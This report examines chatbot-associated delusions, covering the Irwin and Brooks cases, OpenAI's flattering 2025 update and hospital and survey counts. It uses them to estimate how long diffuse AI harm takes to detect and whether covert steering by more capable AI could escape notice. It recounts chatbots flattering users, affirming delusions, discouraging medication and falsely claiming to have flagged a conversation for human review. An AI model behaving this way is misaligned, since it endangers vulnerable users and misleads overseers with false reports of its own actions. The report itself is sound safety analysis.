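# What the slow discovery of chatbot psychological harms implies about noticing diffuse influence by more capable AI

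## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

AI chatbots are programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and people came to use it for advice and companionship as well as work. From the spring of 2025, journalists, families and then doctors described users whose delusions (fixed false beliefs) had begun or deepened during long conversations with a chatbot. The press called this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, treats the phrase "AI-associated psychosis" as a description, not a diagnosis, because the reported cases cannot establish that a chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

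Some of these conversations ran for weeks or months before anyone outside them noticed, and the reports took even longer to show a pattern. That delay matters to people who worry about more capable AI. If harm scattered across private conversations could go unnoticed, a later system that gradually shifted people's beliefs or decisions might too, possibly until it was too late to undo the effects.

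### One conversation, four observers

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, used ChatGPT mostly for his job until he started talking to it about an amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. Most of what follows comes from his lawsuit against OpenAI, as Steakin described it in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (2025), so the details are allegations.

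Irwin thought he had made a discovery. He went from 10 or 15 exchanges a day to more than 1,400 messages over 48 hours in May 2025, and came to believe that he alone could prevent a catastrophe. When he told ChatGPT he hoped he wasn't crazy, it replied, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'", according to Futurism, a technology news site drawing on a Wall Street Journal report.

Irwin's mother saw that he was in distress and confronted him. He told the chatbot about the argument, and it replied that he was fine and that she couldn't understand him. The hospital diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms, a condition psychiatric wards were treating long before chatbots existed. A crisis team noted that Irwin attributed his mania to "string theory" and AI, but a remark like that is easy to treat as another symptom. He spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities between May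 and August.

Doctors can entirely miss a chatbot's influence on a patient. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His doctors thought the drug wasn't working, and his parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. Then a peer-support worker gained his trust and learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called "Noah", which had encouraged him to skip doses.

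OpenAI commented publicly on Irwin's case after he sued, when a spokesperson called it heartbreaking and said the company was reviewing the filings. More is known about what OpenAI heard from Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about three weeks that May convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics. Brooks complained to the company repeatedly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found the replies largely generic, with advice on personalisation settings, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). In one reply, quoted in *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), the company did concede "a critical failure in the safeguards". ChatGPT had also told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

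So a user saw a breakthrough, a mother saw a family crisis, a hospital saw a manic patient and a support desk saw a complaint. Each reading was understandable given what that observer could see, and the stories looked alike only after someone collected them. Irwin's suit was one of seven that lawyers filed together in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* places it in a coordinated California proceeding with similar cases.

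### Terms

A *diffuse harm* is spread over many people, in amounts or places that make each case look isolated or ordinary. For example, the 19-year-old's skipped doses looked like ordinary treatment failure. A *concentrated failure* produces a distinct event, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. The distinction is about visibility, not severity, and a diffuse harm can still be severe for the person affected, as it was for Irwin, who lost his job and his house.

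*Detection lag* is the time from the start of a harm to its recognition as a pattern, and it means little unless both dates are given. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT conspicuously flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and the company knew something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, a lag of three days. The lag for delusions is separate and much longer.

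A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs without the suspected cause. Around 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on extinction risk from AI. The page gives this figure when it considers the objection that the affected users "were about to break anyway". It also puts ChatGPT's daily users at nearly 200 million in August 2025. At that rate, about six million of them would have an episode in their lifetimes even if chatbots did not exist, so a few hundred stories are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

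A single case rarely settles whether a chatbot caused harm, either. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose transcript showed ChatGPT affirming his grandiose beliefs and discouraging him from taking his antipsychotic. He had also taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. Shah and Morrin judged the drugs the likelier cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

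Here, a *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more broadly, to include any system that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The flattering version of ChatGPT from April 2025 fits the broad definition, because OpenAI's own behaviour guidelines discourage flattery, but it is doubtful that it fits the narrow one. Even *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which treats these cases as evidence that developers cannot control what their models steer towards, acknowledges that the models do not appear to be strategic about causing psychosis.

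The remaining terms come from a debate about AI that could take control away from people. The *first critical try* is the first occasion when an alignment failure could not be undone, such as the launch of the first system able to overpower humanity if it tried. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts this with ordinary science, where researchers usually get unlimited retries. A *second chance* is the opportunity to notice and correct a failure before it becomes irreversible. OpenAI used one when it withdrew the April update. A *warning shot* is a limited, visible failure that alerts people to a larger danger, such as an AI agent that copies itself to an outside server and gets caught. People can use a second chance only if they know they have it, so the length of the detection lag matters to the whole debate.

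### How training on approval produces sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and much of it comes from training. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then collects people's judgements of which of two answers they prefer, fits a second program (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let *p* be the share of answers that agree with the belief before this stage, and β the strength of the training. When β is small, the share changes by roughly

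β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

If *p* is 0.2, β is 1 and agreeing answers score half a point higher on average, agreement rises from 20% to about 28%. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, little changes, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero. A modest preference for agreeing answers among raters is enough to produce flattery without anyone asking for it.

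Reward models often score agreement with a mistaken user above correction, but far from always. Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large samples made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had earlier found sycophancy in five AI assistants and attributed part of it to a preference for agreement among people and reward models, while allowing for other causes.

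OpenAI's April update shows the mechanism in a product. User approval helped make the model more sycophantic, and the company then relied on user approval to check for problems. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead.

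### Five dates

Disagreements about how long people took to notice are often disagreements about which dates to subtract.

*Onset* is when the harm begins, and the *first recorded case* is when somebody first writes an instance down. The two can be far apart in time, even for one patient. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department with delusions and hallucinations after a week of illness. They found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months.

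*Recognition* happens when people see separate cases as instances of the same thing. For chatbot delusions, it most likely happened between a Reddit thread in late April 2025 and the newspaper coverage that summer. A prediction doesn't count as recognition. In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, but this was a hypothesis about cases nobody had yet gathered.

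*Measurement* means counting cases by a stated method. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* did this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center by searching behavioural-health notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words, after which two raters sorted the patients by hand. A search like this can move the estimated onset to before anyone was looking for cases. But it finds only what clinicians wrote down, and some patients who admit to using a chatbot do not disclose what they told it. OpenAI has tried counting among its users instead. Shah and Morrin cite its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That figure alone does not separate chatbot harm from the base rate of these conditions.

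*Correction* is when the harm stops or shrinks. It may need two dates, one for the first attempt and one for success. OpenAI began withdrawing its update on 28 April 2025, but Brooks began his conversation on 6 May, and *AI-Induced Psychosis* records ChatGPT still flattering users that August. In October, OpenAI claimed to have cut undesirable responses to users in distress by 65–80%.

The dates can fall in a different order. For example, OpenAI withdrew the April update before anyone had measured its effect on users. In this report, detection lag means the time from onset to recognition. The time from recognition to correction measures how well a company responds, and a long delay there is not evidence that the harm was hard to see.

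### The argument

The worry can now be written as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People recognised the psychological harms of chatbots late.
2. They were late because the harms were diffuse.
3. Influence by more capable AI could be diffuse too.
4. That influence could lack the signs that gave the chatbot harms away.
5. So people may get little warning of it.

Premise 1 depends on when the harms began. Milton reports that in April 2025 ChatGPT became able to draw on details from a user's earlier chats. If medical records or chat logs showed that hardly anyone came to harm before that spring, the lag would shrink to weeks. A more basic doubt is that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, according to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms. If heavy users suffered psychosis no more often than similar people who don't use chatbots, there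 would have been much less to recognise.

Premise 2 attributes the delay to diffuseness, but a strong rival explanation is that the company wasn't looking. The cases were scattered across families and hospitals, while OpenAI held the conversations in one place. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers able to detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, and that nobody had connected them to the rest of its safety process. By Milton's account, when Adler ran OpenAI's own tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages, 86% of the chatbot's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% flattered him as unique. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, by a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, attributes the failure to the company not running the right tests. The premise would be weaker if the tools available at the time could have found cases like these in the logs without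 producing more false alarms than reviewers could handle. It would also be weaker if people had caught other equally diffuse harms soon after they started looking.

Premise 3 concerns what more capable systems could do. One possibility is *covert steering*, which means moving a user towards a position without disclosing that the system favours it, whether or not anyone intended this. Experiments would count against the premise if they showed that such shifts fade within days, or that they go in different directions for different users and cancel out. The premise would also be less plausible if there were good reasons to think that a misaligned system could achieve its goals only through conspicuous acts, such as stealing money or breaking into computers.

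As for premise 4, the signs in Irwin's case were hard to miss once someone looked: a message every two minutes, wild claims about physics, a frightened family, weeks in hospital and a full transcript. A person whom a chatbot had nudged towards a different vote or investment would sleep normally and alarm nobody. The premise would be weaker if subtle steering also left traces, such as a slant that shows up when researchers compare thousands of transcripts, or a difference in opinion between users of rival chatbots.

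Someone could accept all four premises and still resist the conclusion. The same system might first fail conspicuously somewhere else, which would serve as a warning shot. Or its influence might build so slowly, and stay reversible for so long, that people could take years to notice it and still have a second chance.

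## Dating the delay in recognising chatbot-reinforced delusions

People first recognised a pattern of chatbot-reinforced delusions in late April 2025, or within a few weeks of it. The harm could plausibly have begun at any point from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to a software update in March 2025, so the delay was somewhere between about a month and nearly two and a half years.

| Date | Event | What the date marks | Months after ChatGPT's release |
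|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Earliest plausible onset | 0 |
| August 2023 | Søren Østergaard's editorial suggests that chatbots could set off delusions in people prone to psychosis | Prediction | 9 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which becomes ChatGPT's default model | Possible onset | 17 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders get strange emails from users; late in the month an update makes GPT-4o more flattering | Early reports; latest plausible onset | 28 |
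| Late April 2025 | A Reddit thread collects stories of "Chatgpt induced psychosis" | Recognition | 29 |
| May to August 2025 | Rolling Stone, Futurism, the New York Times and others publish cases | Wider recognition | 29–33 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance | Measurement | 35 |
| November 2025 | Danish researchers post a count from psychiatric records | Measurement | 36 |
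| 7 October 2026 | Vanderbilt researchers publish a count from a larger set of records | Measurement | 46 |

### The spring of 2025

The Reddit thread began with a 27-year-old teacher whose partner had become convinced that ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe". It drew more than 1,500 replies, according to If Anyone Builds It, many from people who had watched a friend or relative develop similar beliefs. These people had each known about one case, and the thread showed them that there were others.

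Reporters followed within days. Rolling Stone's article on the thread appeared on 4 May, according to Mind Matters. Futurism covered the story in Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, then published its own cases in June. By the middle of that month, Longreads (2025) was recommending a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill. The outlets' stories hardly overlapped, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, so the press was finding new cases and not just repeating a striking one. By November, the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

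A few people had seen parts of the pattern before the thread. In March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" after ChatGPT told him to stop taking his medication, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They felt it understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

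Late April remains a better date than March for recognition of a harm, though using March would take about a month off every figure that follows. These users were mostly delighted, and the company had noticed only a change in how its chatbot talked. It had little way of learning how many people were coming to harm, because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress.

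### What the hospital records show

Clinicians at Vanderbilt's medical centre in Nashville searched patients' notes because they had noticed more people arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026. The study covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at the centre between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. It classified 28 of them, about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026).

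Of those 28 patients, 24 came in after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. In 64% of cases the chatbot was an amplifier that worsened symptoms the patient already had. In another 21% it was the object of the patient's delusion. It was rarely a catalyst that set off new symptoms.

Bergson and colleagues also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. Only 29% of them were in a first episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will always supply. Another plausible explanation is that first episodes tend to come in early adulthood, and young adults use chatbots more.

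The study comes from a single medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated the scale its raters used. The lack of validation matters most for the split between amplifier and catalyst, which depends on whether symptoms began before the patient used the chatbot. Raters working from clinical notes know only what the clinician wrote about that timing. With 28 patients, moving three from one category to another would change each category's share by about 11 percentage points.

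John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, read the news reports and expected a wave of such patients in his clinic. None came, and he said that what emergency departments and outpatient clinics were seeing seemed "very different" from the press accounts, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). But the 28 patients in just over 40 months amount to fewer than one a month across a whole medical centre, so a single psychiatrist could easily see none and sensibly conclude that little was going on. Torous's experience is also what one would expect if the problem were small.

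Before Vanderbilt's count, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had posted a similar one, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, in November 2025, ahead of its journal publication. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both, which ChatGPT supplied. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read all the notes and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions (11 cases), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as to understand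 their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The two counts don't give comparable rates. The Danish researchers included any apparent harm to mental health, while the Vanderbilt researchers included only psychosis, and staff in neither place routinely asked patients about chatbots. The Danish records help date the delay because they stop in June 2025, only weeks after the first press reports. Doctors and nurses had therefore recorded most of these cases individually before there was a recognised pattern.

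### What OpenAI counted

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

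The estimates are rough, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains why. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in how the company identifies them can change the totals a lot, and a search broad enough to catch most of them also catches people who are fine. Clinicians judging whether a chatbot reply was acceptable also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

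OpenAI's rate for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of users in a week, is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, which covered psychiatric patients over more than three years. But OpenAI's figure includes the base rate of these illnesses, whereas Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose notes tied the illness to a chatbot. The true rate at which chatbots made people worse could be far from both.

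The OpenAI figure doesn't show when the trouble started either, because the company's safety team took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. By most accounts, GPT-5 flattered users less. To date the onset, OpenAI would have to run the same count on conversations from 2023 and 2024. According to its announcement, OpenAI added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models in October 2025, 35 months after it launched ChatGPT. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

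### The length of the delay

The table gives approximate intervals, in months, from each plausible onset.

| If the harm began with... | To the Reddit thread (April 2025) | To OpenAI's estimates (October 2025) | To the Vanderbilt count (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release (November 2022) | 29 | 35 | 46 |
| GPT-4o's release (May 2024) | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| The late-March update (March 2025) | 1 | 7 | 18 |

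Only the first column of figures gives the detection lag. The others show how long it took to quantify the problem. The clinicians who began the Vanderbilt study did so because they had already noticed the problem, so the nearly four years between ChatGPT's release and the study overstate the detection lag.

The table includes the late-March update because OpenAI went back to that version when it withdrew its notoriously flattering April update, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The March version then remained the default until August. If it did most of the damage, people spotted the pattern about a month after the harm began, and most of the harm came afterwards. Most of the delay would then have been in correcting the problem after people had noticed it.

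That can't be the full explanation, though. Four of Vanderbilt's 28 patients came in before GPT-4o existed, so there were at least a few cases in ChatGPT's first year and a half. The date of onset depends partly on what "onset" means. The first case came early, perhaps very early. Cases became common enough for anyone to have a fair chance of noticing them later, at a point that is much harder to date.

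### Why the onset is uncertain

At Vanderbilt, cases arrived about once every four months before GPT-4o and about once a month after it. The model may explain the increase, since Bergson and colleagues note that the later cases coincide with GPT-4o's documented sycophancy. But GPT-4o had been available for ten months before the March 2025 update, and the complaints about flattery that embarrassed OpenAI were about that update and the next one. If flattery was responsible, most of the 24 later cases should fall after March 2025.

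Or perhaps more people were using chatbots. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Use therefore grew at least eightfold, while Vanderbilt's monthly cases rose between four and five times. If people in Nashville took up chatbots at close to the worldwide rate, growth in use could account for much of the rise in cases, even if no version of ChatGPT was more dangerous than the last. In that case, the harm began in 2022 at a level too low to see, and the correct lag is 29 months.

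The remaining possibility is that doctors began to ask about chatbots. They might have ignored a patient's mention of ChatGPT in 2023, but would have written it down in late 2025. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard accepts that staff's growing awareness of the technology explains part of the increase in the Danish records. This is probably a bigger problem at Vanderbilt, whose records run for almost a year after the press reports. The Danish records stop before most clinicians could have read about AI psychosis, and they still show a clear increase. Greater awareness of the syndrome therefore can't explain all of the Danish increase, although greater familiarity with chatbots might.

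The three explanations predict different patterns of cases. If the model was the cause, cases should have fallen after GPT-5 took over in August 2025. If wider use was the cause, they should have kept rising, including among users of other chatbots. If doctors were asking about chatbot use more often, the new records should include many patients whose conversations happened months or years earlier. All three probably contributed, and 28 patients are too few to separate their effects.

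A detection lag of about 11 months, counted from the release of GPT-4o, is a reasonable working estimate if reported with its range of one to 29 months. Even 29 months is short compared with the decades it has taken to recognise some other slow harms, but 11 months is long compared with the time between major new AI models. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times before anyone saw the pattern.

### Dependence on AI companions

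Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder still to date. OpenAI staff were arguing about it in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, because an app called Replika was using the company's language model to let people create AI friends. The dependence became obvious when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings, as Steven Adler recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company did not study its own users' emotional attachment until the autumn of 2024, when it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 people and follow 981 others for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average,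 but this doesn't establish whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used ChatGPT more. The findings came out in March 2025, and a proposal to nudge people to take breaks during long sessions then lapsed for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The delay from Replika to the published findings is about five years, but people had noticed the problem at the start, so the delay could also be counted as almost nothing. Individual cases have no clear first day either, because a person who is becoming dependent looks like a satisfied customer for much of the time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbot safety, describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that develop over time, even when nothing the chatbot writes is overtly unsafe.

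### How these dates can mislead

The March 2025 emails were strange messages from happy customers, sent to executives who presumably get many strange emails, and they look like an obvious alarm only in hindsight. To judge whether OpenAI should have understood them, we would need to know how many other odd patterns turned up in the same inboxes that spring and came to nothing. Hindsight also affects the hospital counts, because a researcher reading a note from 2023 knows what AI psychosis is supposed to look like, which the clinician who wrote it didn't. The counts can show that patients were ill in 2023, but not that a good doctor would have seen the connection to chatbots.

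Østergaard's editorial of August 2023, published nine months after ChatGPT appeared, was a prediction rather than a discovery. He illustrated the danger with invented cases, such as a patient who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. He later called the idea a "gut feeling" that came from trying out chatbots himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Counting the editorial as detection would make the lag from GPT-4o minus nine months and imply that the world ignored a known problem for almost two years. Few people read the editorial at first. It was getting about 100 views a month in May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June, as Dolan notes, so most of its readers arrived after the news had made it look prophetic.

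The editorial gave people a reason to look. The Danish search needed only a list of words and two people to read the results, and a hospital with electronic notes could have done the same in 2024. Some of the delay therefore happened because nobody checked. But it isn't clear how much checking would have achieved. At Vanderbilt, a search in May 2024 would have found about four patients among many thousands, enough for an interesting case series at most.

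Recognising a pattern can also be mistaken for proving its cause. The Reddit thread showed that many families had similar stories, but not that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. The hospital counts don't show that either, because they can't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot. The 28 patients in Vanderbilt's second group had delusions about AI with no sign of having used it, presumably because people who become psychotic build their delusions out of whatever is around them, and AI was in the news. Some of the patients who did use chatbots might have had much the same illness without them, but with a different theme.

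Individual case reports go a little further, because a doctor can examine the patient's history. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old who first became psychotic during a period of chatbot use. Even they say it is unclear how far the cases in the media reflect new illness and how far they reflect an existing illness getting worse. If chatbots mostly aggravate psychosis that is already under way, as the Vanderbilt ratings suggest, people took about a year to notice a fairly small addition to a common illness, which is less alarming than taking a year to notice a new one. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions in vulnerable people, but he calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone has tested it.

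## Working out when a thinly spread effect becomes visible

Whether an 11-month detection lag is slow depends on how soon anyone could have noticed, and that depends partly on the number of cases. People can't see a pattern in a rare harm until someone has gathered enough of them. A small change in what everybody thinks is a different problem because it may produce no cases to gather.

### Rare cases

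Vanderbilt's count comes to 1.3 cases per 10,000 psychiatric patients over about 40 months. At that rate, a doctor with 500 patients should expect 500 × 0.00013 = 0.065 cases. If cases are independent, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the doctor a 93.7% chance of seeing none, a 6.1% chance of seeing one, and about a 0.2% chance of seeing two or more.

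A single case seldom suggests a pattern. A thousand doctors like this one would have about 65 affected patients between them, but only two of the doctors would have seen more than one. The true rate may well be higher than the recorded one. Østergaard said of the Danish records that "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg", according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. But even if the rate were three times Vanderbilt's and the doctor recognised every case, the chance of seeing more than one would be only 1.7%.

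Pooling patients quickly improves the odds. At Vanderbilt's rate, a group of clinicians with about 13,000 patients has an even chance of seeing at least two cases, and a group with 36,500 has a 95% chance. A big medical centre has that many patients, but its staff still have to tell each other about the cases they see. A Reddit thread gathers cases more efficiently because people with a case to report come looking for it.

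Cases are also unevenly spread across doctors. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their patients' chatbot use for a January 2026 article. One of them, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento, had seen two cases among about 30 people she evaluated the previous year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). If cases fell at random at Vanderbilt's rate, the odds against her seeing two would be about 130,000 to one. Presumably courts and colleagues send her unusual patients, and a newspaper that asks 100 clinicians about chatbots will hear from those with the most to tell. Still, specialists like her could notice a pattern long before the average doctor.

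A survey can pool observations deliberately. MegaDoctor News' *Patients Increasingly Use Chatbots as Therapists, Psychologists Report* says the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to take part in an April 2026 survey on chatbots and mental health. If each had 50 patients, they would see more than a million people between them. Psychologists who have seen something strange are probably more likely to reply, so a survey like this is better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring how common it is.

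### An excess over the base rate

So far the doctor has been able to tell a chatbot case from any other. If the cases look like ordinary psychosis, they show up only as a rise in the total number of cases, which normal variation can hide.

The typical random variation in a Poisson count is the square root of the expected number. Factories use this to decide when a count of defects is suspicious. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) sets the upper limit at the expected count plus three times its square root. A process with nothing wrong exceeds that limit by chance only about once in 700 checks. If a hospital system expects 1,000 psychotic episodes a year, the square root is 31.6, so the total would stand out after about 95 extra cases. In a country that expects 100,000, it would take about 949.

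The country can spot a rise of just under 1%, where the hospital system needs 9.5%, but that smaller rise still amounts to a large number of people, 949. The country also gets this advantage only if somebody adds up the figures. If 100 hospital systems each expect 1,000 cases and watch only their own totals, chatbots could cause about 9,500 extra episodes before the typical system reached its detection limit.

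All of this assumes that the expected number is known exactly, which makes the rule optimistic. Suppose the estimate of the base rate is typically off by some fraction *u*. The excess then has to stand out from both kinds of error, and the rule becomes

3 × √(expected + (*u* × expected)²).

| Expected cases | Extra cases needed if the base rate is exact | If it is typically off by 1% | If it is typically off by 5% |
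|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 | 99 | 177 |
| 100,000 | 949 | 3,146 | 15,030 |

With a 5% error in the base rate, cases would have to rise by about 15% for the effect to be visible nationally, hardly better than the 18% needed in the hospital system. Having more cases reduces the relative size of random variation but doesn't correct an error in the base rate.

Errors of this size are realistic in psychiatry. *Temporal trends of psychiatric disorders incidence by sex, education and immigration status* followed about five million Swedish adults from 2004 to 2019. New diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and conduct disorders rose by an average of 18.8% a year, while rates for some other disorders fell by up to 5.7% a year. Estimates of incidence also differ between studies. *Prevalence and incidence of treated schizophrenia*, a German study, found 3.3 to 4.1 new cases per 100,000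 children and adolescents, while an earlier French study found 9.

*Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* notes that disease counts often vary more than the Poisson formula allows. If the variance is four times the average, the excess needed for detection doubles. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested several methods on years of weekly reports and found that the false alarm rate rose substantially with the usual number of cases, so common diseases were the hardest to monitor even though they supplied the most data.

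This problem largely didn't arise with chatbot delusions because their content was so odd. Delusions about ChatGPT had almost no background rate, since the product was new. Where the expected number of cases is one, the square-root rule puts the limit at four (it is only a rough guide for numbers this small), so a handful of similar stories was enough. Families on Reddit could recognise the theme without knowing how many people become psychotic in a normal year. But a chatbot that worsened somebody's ordinary paranoia about the neighbours would have left no such clue.

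### Scott Alexander's survey

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, estimated the rate with a reader survey, which gives a useful check on the hospital figures. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked his readers to take the survey without telling them the subject, and 4,156 did. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

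About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had 150 people in this circle, or 623,400 people in all, which gives about one case per 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander then sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly and that seemed to fit. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, the person had no known risk factors and had picked up strange ideas but was otherwise mostly normal. The other six people, 10% of the total, had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. Counting only people like these six, he estimated the rate at 1 in 100,000 a year.

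Epidemiologists use this approach, called network scale-up, to count groups that are hard to reach. It assumes that a group makes up the same share of people's acquaintances as it does of the population, as *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator* explains. *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men*, a Japanese study, lists three conditions for this to work: everyone is equally likely to know members of the group, people know the relevant facts about their acquaintances, and they can recall those facts quickly and accurately.

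Alexander tested his method by also asking about identical twins and people called Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% of people were twins and 1.2% were Michaels, against true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess at the size of a reader's circle, though perhaps a little high. Scaling it down to match the true figure for Michaels would raise the estimate to about 1 in 7,500.

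But a friend who believes that a chatbot has chosen him as its prophet may keep quiet about it, whereas everyone knows if a friend is called Michael. *Population size estimation of female sex workers using network scale-up method*, a study in the Iranian city of Kermanshah, calls this transparency barrier bias and says it can lead to undercounting. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only cases severe enough for friends to notice. If friends notice a third of cases, the loose rate is closer to 1 in 2,700.

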